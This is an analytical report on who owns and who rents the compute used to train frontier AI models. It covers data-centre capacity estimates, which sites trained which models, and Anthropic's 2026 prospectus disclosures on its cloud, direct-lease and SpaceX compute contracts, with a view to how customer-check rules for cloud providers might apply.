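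This overstates the labs' share, because a longer delay also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running and that OpenAI had fewer Blackwell chips. At the low end of Epoch AI's ranges for these effects, the five labs would have had about 5.4 million H100e, or 45% of the total. The rented share would hardly change, at 49%, because the longer delay lowers OpenAI's compute as well as DeepMind's and Meta's.

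Epoch AI does not fully break down who used the rest, but suggests it went to smaller developers of language models, companies running models whose weights anyone can download, and work on other kinds of AI, such as image generation, biology and robotics. So cloud companies have many large customers besides frontier labs, and a provider could not assume that every big cluster it rents out is for frontier training.

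That could change within a few years. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is then:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five years. Long before that, the two companies would probably find it harder to keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

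### Why use is not the same as training

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, nearly three-quarters of its reported cloud bill. Most of its compute that year went to experiments rather than inference or final training runs, according to Epoch AI. The share used for inference rose to about half in 2025.

Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on research. It spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, or about 60% of its compute spending, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. Its prospectus reports $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

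Final training runs account for only a small part of research spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate how much three developers spent on the runs that produced their released models. They divide the number of operations in each run by the speed that chips reach in practice, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

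| Developer | Research and development compute | Part spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed, because researchers often leave chips idle between experiments or lose time to failed jobs, while developers plan final runs to keep the chips busy.

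If OpenAI still used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs at the end of 2025, those runs would have taken up an average of 87,000 H100e over a year, or 5% of its fleet. If all of that computing time had gone into one 100-day run, OpenAI's largest run would have needed about 320,000 H100e, or less than a fifth of its fleet.

The rented share of research compute may also be a little lower than the rented share of all compute. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 1.6 million H100e for research and development, if they split their chips the way they split their spending. DeepMind may have had about 1 million. The two renters' share of research compute would be 47% if Meta's lab and SpaceXAI devoted half of their compute to research, and 42% if they devoted three-quarters.

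A final training run needs so few of a lab's chips that knowing whether the lab owns or rents most of its compute isn't enough to tell where it trains. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta's lab rented about 9% of its compute at the end of 2025. Those 91,000 H100e would have been just enough to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days if they were all in one cluster.

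## Individual data centres and models: where frontier training takes place

Epoch AI's public dataset *Data centers* covers 99 individual data centres. The largest include sites that OpenAI and Anthropic rent and sites that Google and Meta run for their own use. They also include two sites in Memphis that xAI built for itself, which its new parent, SpaceX, now rents out in whole or in part. There is good evidence on who uses many of these sites, but much less on which models were trained there.

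### Measuring a site from outside

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside a building, but they can photograph the cooling equipment around it. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units at a site and estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

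IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the peak power of the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

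The next step is to convert power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

Often the type of chip is unknown, so Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the chips it was buying a quarter earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, this means a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7.

If the number of chips is known, the calculation can be reversed to estimate power as a check. The first building at the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, probably has about 50,000 GB200 chips. At 2,090 watts each, they would draw 104 megawatts. Crusoe, the company that built the site, reported 103 megawatts. These chips provide about 127,000 H100e, so eight such buildings provide just over a million.

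Permits and company statements help to fill the gaps. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application often lists the planned buildings and the owner. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate estimates of total power per building, including cooling, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147 megawatts.

An estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 600 megawatts could easily have 430 or 840. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's model for evaporative cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, but the equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The current estimate for the one working building there is 369 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment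 outside, so analysts rely more on permits and on how long buildings usually take to start operating once they have a roof.

It is also hard to tell when a finished building starts operating. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 760,000 H100e by late May, which would have made it the largest in the world. Infrared drone video from the end of August showed that some of the site's tent-like buildings were still not running. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 419,000 H100e in May, well below Amazon's Indiana campus.

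Few outsiders can check this work against another estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies instead of publishing it, and that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

The dataset's coverage has improved quickly. In November 2025 it included an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 it included 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Most of its sites are in the United States. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, including a newcomer's cluster of 30,000 H100s, which would draw less than 50 megawatts.

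### The largest sites in late 2026

The first five rows of the table are the top five sites in Epoch AI's ranking in early December. The others are a selection of large or important sites, so some of similar size may be missing. Their figures are the latest available estimates. The table treats the chip owner as the building owner unless the records name another landlord. At each site where the chip owner is known, it also seems to operate the computing service, so the chip owner and operator share a column.

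| Site | H100e | Building owner | Chip owner and operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | Crusoe and Blue Owl | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | 818,000 | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | Meta and QTS | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | QTS | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
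| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | 637,000 | Google | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | DayOne | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 446,000 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 276,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Madison, Mississippi | 214,000 | Amazon | Amazon | Possibly Anthropic |

Outside customers rent all of Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 1, which together have 2.1 million H100e, or 30% of the table's 7 million. SpaceXAI rents out part of Colossus 2, and Microsoft and Amazon probably rent out at least part of the two Fairwater sites and the Mississippi campus. In total, seven of the ten sites are probably rented out at least in part. If OpenAI and Anthropic used all of the Fairwater and Mississippi sites, the rented share of H100e would be about half, before counting any of Colossus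 2.

A list of the largest sites understates how much compute Google has, because Google spreads its chips over many medium-sized campuses. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, 14 Google campuses had about 1.5 million H100e in total, excluding a second building at Pryor that opened later. None had more than about 220,000. The table is therefore a poor guide to what share of all frontier compute is rented, and estimates of each lab's total compute are a better one.

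**Project Rainier.** Amazon cleared the land at New Carlisle in 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the campus at 300,000 H100e in June 2025, 471,000 at the end of that year and 818,000 in October 2026. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. That is about 330,000 H100e, which fits the estimate for that time. The last increase is less certain because it relies on a rule of thumb about when two newly roofed buildings would open. The campus needs more power than Abilene but has about a fifth less computing capacity, because Trainium2 does less work per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

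Rainier extends beyond this campus to sites in Pennsylvania and Mississippi, according to Albergotti (2025), *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*. The Mississippi part is probably the Madison campus, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* calls Anthropic's use of it speculative.

**Abilene.** OpenAI's site grew from one working building in September 2025 to six a year later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk as saying on 10 September 2026 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings. Those six have about 764,000 H100e. All eight would have just over a million, assuming the last two opened by November, as their construction schedule suggested.

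Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, will own the chips instead of Oracle at two of the American sites, in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas. A rule requiring established cloud companies to check their customers might not cover SoftBank.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites are harder to classify because it is unclear how much of each OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* list both OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users. QTS, a data-centre developer, built the Atlanta site, and Microsoft is the tenant. When that site opened, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would be one of its biggest customers, which implies that it would have others. Microsoft plans to expand the Wisconsin site to about 4.5 million H100e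 by 2028, ten times its current size.

**Colossus.** xAI built both Colossus sites for its own use. It converted a former Electrolux factory into Colossus 1 in 2024 and had 200,000 GPUs there by February 2025. Anthropic now rents the whole site, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes the company began using it by June 2026. Colossus 2 opened in October 2025 with about 110,000 GB200s, and its computing capacity was roughly five times as large by early December 2026.

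Colossus 2 now has several users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by the newsletter author measuredai, adds Reflection AI, a start-up building open models, which gained access to GB300 chips there in June 2026. SpaceX announced the same month that it would buy Cursor. If the deal closed in the third quarter as planned, the company that rented capacity to Cursor is now its parent.

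**Google and Meta.** Prometheus combines Meta's own buildings, large tents and space in other companies' data centres, but Meta owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projected that it would reach 770,000 H100e on 30 November 2026, when two on-site power plants were due to be fully working. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects over 4 million H100e by early 2028 for Meta's next flagship site, in Louisiana. Meta will therefore still have very large sites of its own, even as it rents more from cloud companies.

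The figure for Google's Pryor site is among the least certain. In June, Epoch AI expected about 310,000 H100e there, but its *Google Pryor (North)* page now gives 637,000. The page lists TPUv5p and v5e chips, which match the older building's 490 H100e per megawatt. The second building has about 1,940 per megawatt, so its estimate must be based on much newer chips. Google may also use the site for search or rent part of it to cloud customers.

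The world's largest site was first owned by its user, then rented, then shared. Colossus 1 became the largest in September 2024, when its owner, xAI, was its only user. From June 2025, the largest was always a rented site, either New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, or Fairwater Atlanta, probably used by OpenAI. Colossus 2, which is shared, overtook them in June 2026. Epoch AI's list of record-holders applies each site's current user to every date, so it names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in 2024, and a yearly count of rented sites based on it would be wrong for that year.

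### Inference, and training runs that span sites

All ten sites in the table have enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If 88,000 H100s could finish that run in 100 days, Abilene could finish it in about nine days, provided all its chips worked on it at the same efficiency. Labs rarely use a whole site for a single run. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a data centre can run many jobs at once and may have several users.

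Anthropic, for example, uses Rainier for both training and inference. Albergotti reported in October 2025 that inference used most of its chips. Even if inference had used two-thirds of the Indiana campus at the end of 2025, the remaining 157,000 H100e could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight weeks.

A single run can also use more than one site. Google said in its 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0 that it had trained the largest version on TPUs in several data centres. Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company executive says that training a model now takes several data centres. The two Fairwater sites together have about 1.2 million H100e, which would put them second in the table if they counted as one. Meta plans to connect AI sites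 hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

Customer checks could still work when training is distributed across sites. Microsoft owns the chips at both Fairwater sites and could add up what one customer used. Checks would be more difficult if a developer split a run between two providers, because each would see only its own part. Splitting a run this way is also harder for the developer, who would need a fast connection between the sites and might have to make different types of chip work together. SpaceX had trouble with both problems even between its own data centres.

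It is easier to run different stages of training in different places. Microsoft lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data production as separate jobs with different requirements. A developer could pre-train a model on its own chips and rent others for the later stages, each of which needs fewer operations than the whole. A single model may therefore be trained in more than one place.

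### Whose machines trained which models

Developers' own statements are the best evidence on individual models, though few name a building. The table uses technical reports, model cards and launch announcements along with the records above. "Owned" means the developer or its parent company held the chips.

| Year | Model | Machines used for training | How the developer held them |
|---|---|---|---|
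| 2023 | GPT-4 | A supercomputer that Microsoft built for it | Rented |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta's clusters, with some fine-tuning on an outside cloud | Mostly owned |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google TPUs in several data centres | Owned |
| 2024 | Claude 3 | Amazon's and Google's clouds | Rented |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B | 16,000 H100s at Meta | Owned |
| 2024 | Grok 2 | 20,000 H100s at Oracle | Rented |
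| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s at DeepSeek | Owned |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | Microsoft's cloud, site unknown | Rented |
| 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Colossus 1 | Owned |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Google TPUs in several data centres | Owned |
| 2025 | Later Claude models | Project Rainier planned, other sites unknown | Rented |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | H800s, owner unknown | Unknown |
| 2026 | OpenAI's models | Probably Fairwater, possibly others | Rented |
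| 2026 | Meta's models | Unknown | Probably owned, possibly part rented |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Partly Huawei chips, site unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the hardware, so the evidence about it comes from Microsoft. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* quotes executives who said that Microsoft had built one supercomputer for GPT-3 and another for GPT-4, and was building a third for the next generation. In 2024 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the three machines to a shark, an orca and a whale. Microsoft did not give the number of chips, but these statements leave little doubt that OpenAI used Microsoft's machines.

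Anthropic has consistently rented from more than one company. Semafor's *Amazon's Trainium chips to be tested by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic trained earlier versions of Claude on Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and agreed to use Rainier for the next version. According to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*, Amazon said when it opened Rainier that the project gave Anthropic more than five times the compute used for earlier versions of its models. It is unclear which Claude models were trained there. Anthropic could have used Rainier, TPUs or one of the Colossus sites for its 2026 models.

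OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so their models almost certainly trained on rented chips even where the site is unknown. Not knowing the site therefore matters less for coverage than it might seem, but it leaves uncertain which provider could have observed the run.

xAI is the clearest case of a developer that changed its source of compute. It trained Grok 2 on Oracle's chips and was still using Oracle's cloud in 2024, after Colossus 1 had opened. In February 2025, on the day it launched Grok 3, it reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at Colossus. A rule that covered cloud companies' customers would have applied to Grok 2 but not to Grok 3 or Grok 4.

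Meta could be moving from its own clusters towards rented ones. measuredai reports in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* that Meta had two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each in late 2023. Either was large enough to train Llama 3 405B. Meta's large deals with outside cloud companies began only in late 2025, so they can't have contributed much to the Llama models. Models it trained in 2026 might have used its own chips, rented ones or both.

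Smaller developers also train on rented frontier-scale sites. According to measuredai, Cursor ran part of the reinforcement learning for its Composer model at Colossus 2. Previously, neither Cursor nor the site's owner would have been listed among frontier labs and cloud providers.

The split among American developers is fairly stable from year to year. OpenAI and Anthropic rent, Google and Meta use their own chips, and xAI switched from one approach to the other between 2024 and 2025. The record of who trained where is becoming less detailed. Three of the four entries for 2024 give the number of chips, but none of the entries for 2026 do. Meta and SpaceXAI are also becoming harder to classify.

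### Chinese developers

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on its own cluster. The model's technical report gives a total of 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is about 57 days on a cluster one-fortieth the size of the one needed for Grok 4. Cloud companies could not have detected this run, and a rule aimed at very large runs would probably not have covered it anyway.

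It is less clear how DeepSeek trained V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters reported DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training. This could mean pre-training, which needs the most compute, or a later, smaller stage, and Huawei's statement doesn't specify which. Using the chips also would not show whether DeepSeek owned or rented them.

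Moonshot AI said in its report on its Kimi K2 model that it used a cluster of H800s, but did not say who owned them. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has its own cloud business and large data centres. Its data centre at Zhangbei in northern China had about 130,000 H100e in early 2026, and Epoch AI lists Alibaba as both owner and user. Alibaba may well have trained Qwen on its own chips, but no firm evidence ties a particular Qwen model to this site.

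Among other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai rent most or all of their research compute. ByteDance rents from Oracle and also uses chips in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* now lists ByteDance as the "speculative" owner of the chips at a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to the data-centre company VNET, so ByteDance probably both rents and owns compute.

Known sites in China are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, about 5% of what Colossus 2 now has. It could in theory complete a run the size of Grok 4's in a little under four months, but it would probably take longer, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western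 chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

Data centres outside China therefore matter. The American rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in South-East Asia suggests that some had been renting there. The largest known site in the region is a Malaysian campus, which Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* entry estimates at 584,000 H100e. The owner of its chips is unknown. The campus has about seven times the computing capacity of Horinger, enough for several frontier training runs at once. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States would need a know-your-customer scheme or something similar to find out how China uses compute. To apply such a scheme at Nusajaya, a regulator would first have to find out which company owns the chips and could check who uses them.

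## Contracts and filings: who controls the chips labs use

Contracts usually show who owns the chips in a building, which satellite images rarely do. Most of what outsiders know about labs' contracts comes from press releases and leaks. The main exception is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which the company filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 and 10 November.

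By the second amendment, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft will receive at least $276 billion of this, or 31%. Much of the rest pays for chips that Anthropic leases itself and for the buildings and power they need.

### Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

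Anthropic owes each of the three companies a minimum amount. The table uses figures from the 2 November amendment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) spreads these figures evenly over each contract to get a yearly average.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
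| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

The minimums add up to an average of about $34 billion a year. In late 2025, OpenAI was paying roughly $1.75 an hour per H100e. At that price, $34 billion a year would rent about 2.2 million H100e, nearly twice Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity.

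Google's minimum rose by $6.8 billion between the October filing and the first amendment. Anthropic has also committed to more TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, partly from Google, and expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for it. Its table of commitments excludes this estimate because the amount depends on prices and how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

Two of these suppliers also finance Anthropic on terms tied to compute. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments that Anthropic can draw as it reaches computing capacity milestones. Google has promised up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and to conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies. Neither gets much formal control in return. Zinner reports that both hold non-voting shares and that the agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although either company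 can waive its own cap.

### Anthropic Direct

In a typical cloud contract, one company supplies the chips, runs them and arranges the building and power. Anthropic Direct divides these jobs among several companies. Anthropic secures buildings and power first and leases chips later, when it has a better idea of how many it needs.

Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its agreements for power and data centres run for 20, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A single building could therefore house several generations of chips. Anthropic can run its models on several kinds of chip, including AMD's, so it has some choice about what to install.

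The programme grew out of a $50 billion plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025 for sites in Texas and New York. Anthropic's partner was Fluidstack, which develops and runs AI data centres. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called the plan the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through companies like Amazon and Google. The first facility opened in 2026.

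"Directly" doesn't mean Anthropic owns the sites. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure.

Anthropic says it is making the change mainly because it expects direct leases to cost less in the long run and wants to depend less on its competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own compute needs first, and could learn about its business from supplying it. Checks on cloud customers would also rely on what providers can learn about their customers' business.

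### How a direct lease works

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes Anthropic's 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf. TeraWulf is due to deliver the space in 2027 and 2028. If all 401 megawatts were for computing equipment, the site could hold Blackwell chips equivalent to nearly half a million H100s.

Anthropic has also helped set up Theseus Infrastructure, a new company that will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would own the company. Some of Anthropic's power agreements require it to pay whether or not it uses the electricity, and to cover the full fuel cost of on-site gas-fired generators.

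The chips need separate financing. In the best-documented case, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged loans for a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the chips. The vehicle bought Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which makes the TPUs, guarantees $29 billion of the vehicle's roughly $35 billion of debt. Most of the lenders' money is therefore safe even if Anthropic can't pay, as long as Broadcom can.

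Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the prospectus was public, put the deal at about $36 billion while the arrangers were still looking for lenders. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion and mentions a preliminary $36 billion follow-on. Since $35 billion and $36 billion add up to $71 billion, the total probably includes the follow-on, which may not have closed.

Fluidstack seems to handle the last step, installing and running the chips, at its sites for Anthropic. At some of these sites, it also leases the building from a developer, and Google has agreed to cover the lease payments if Fluidstack can't. Google can therefore have a financial interest in a site that isn't part of its cloud, and it may also have designed the chips there.

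The table compares this arrangement with two sites that Anthropic rents from a single provider. The direct column combines several deals because it is unclear which buildings house the vehicle's TPUs.

| Role | Anthropic Direct | Amazon's Indiana campus | Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the chips | Financing vehicle or Broadcom | Amazon | SpaceX |
| Provides the building | TeraWulf, Theseus or another landlord | Amazon | SpaceX |
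| Operates the machines | Fluidstack or a similar company | Amazon | SpaceX |
| Uses the chips | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The Indiana campus and Colossus 1 each have one company that does everything except use the chips. A direct lease makes it less clear whom a customer-check rule would bind, because the landlord may know little about the computing inside and the operator may own nothing.

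Broadcom appears in the table as an owner because it also leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay this rent with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* calls this a loan, which in effect it is. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note at 9% grows to about $1.09 billion in a year.

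It is unclear whether the vehicle owns some of the same chips that Broadcom leases to Anthropic, and the companies redacted the price per group of chips in the public contracts. The notes also make Anthropic's compute harder to estimate, because an estimate based on its cash payments would miss any chips whose rent it paid in notes.

### Neoclouds and the Nscale deal

Anthropic is also buying from neoclouds. Its largest such deal with a published value is a $45 billion agreement with Nscale for capacity at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* reports that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site but withdrew in the summer of 2026. The full 1.35-gigawatt campus would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for AI processors. Anthropic's $45 billion wouldn't cover that cost, so the deal may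 be for only part of the campus.

This is dedicated capacity, not a direct lease, because Nscale sells a computing service. But the campus doesn't exist yet, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to finance it. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of the contract is worth about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue. In September, Nscale filed to go public (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*).

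Smaller suppliers include Akamai, with a seven-year contract worth $11.6 billion, and CoreWeave, with a contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai, and the CoreWeave deal appears in CoreWeave's press releases but in neither company's SEC filings. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and landlords and found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet refers to its customer as "a private company". Outsiders therefore can't compile a complete list of Anthropic's suppliers from any one document, including the prospectus.

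### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from under $500 billion to just over $900 billion. Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) starts from purchases of cloud computing. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers an 11-month period, while AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits.

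| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases, at 30 June 2026 | Global Data Center Hub, from the filing |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not started, at 30 June 2026 | Global Data Center Hub, from the filing |
| About $245 billion | Minimum obligations added after 30 June | Global Data Center Hub, from the filing |
| $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
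| $517 billion | Deals signed over 11 months | The Information |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals plus the estimate for later TPUs | Forlini |
| $671.5 billion | Known contracts at face value | AIStockWire |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, 2 November amendment | Rijo, from the filing |
| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases, 10 November amendment | EconoTimes, from the filing |

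The measures in the October filing overlap, so the first three rows can't be added together. The last row is the most complete, but it probably leaves out the estimate for later TPUs.

Some press figures need correcting. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but the filing lists only $54.6 billion of purchases and $50.2 billion of unstarted leases for that date. Kahn describes $389.9 billion of the cloud purchases as a minimum, but that total combines the October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft with the maximum Anthropic could spend with SpaceX, $120.5 billion. Kahn's $750 billion also seems to include the later TPUs, since $475 billion, $125.2 billion of chip leases and $150 billion add up to almost exactly that.

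### How much of the committed capacity is direct

The $125.2 billion is Anthropic's rent over five years for chips under Anthropic Direct, excluding interest. The direct share of the $900.9 billion is therefore at least 14%.

Subtracting the contracts with cloud companies from the total gives an upper limit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion. Nscale, Akamai and CoreWeave add about $63 billion, and the neocloud Lambda probably adds about $40 billion, judging from what is left of Kahn's $475 billion. The remainder is $521 billion, or 58% of the total. If the total also includes SpaceX's full $120.5 billion, subtracting that lowers the remainder to 44%. Some of the remainder could belong to unreported cloud contracts, so the true share is probably lower.

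These percentages measure money, and a 20-year power agreement costs a lot without adding any chips. Yearly payments are a better guide to capacity. The chip leases come to $25 billion a year. At the Monarch campus, processors make up about two-thirds of the cost. At that ratio, leasing the same chips with a building and power would cost about $38 billion a year.

| Source of compute | Approximate payments per year |
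|---|---|
| Direct | $38 billion |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | $34 billion |
| Neoclouds and Akamai | $20 billion |
| SpaceX, if neither side cancels | $37 billion |

Direct leases make up 29% of this table, or 41% without SpaceX. The neocloud row assumes five-year terms for Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave. The comparison also assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere, which would understate the direct share if direct leases are cheaper. Roughly a third of the capacity Anthropic has committed to therefore seems to be direct, and very little of it was working in 2026.

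### SpaceX as a seller of compute

Anthropic has been arranging compute outside the large cloud providers, and SpaceX has become a kind of cloud provider by renting much of Colossus to competitors.

Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX dates from May 2026 and runs to May 2029, at $1.25 billion a month. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the capacity at more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. If the fee covered only 220,000 GPUs, each would cost about $7.80 an hour, more than three times the one-year contract price of an H100 in April. The real price is probably lower, because the contract covers capacity at two clusters, and some of the GPUs are faster than an H100.

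The companies expanded the arrangement several times up to October. Anthropic could now spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029. It expects SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026, when the monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion, two and a half times the original.

Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. Even at the full monthly rate, it would then pay at most $25 billion from October 2026 onwards, about a fifth of the headline figure.

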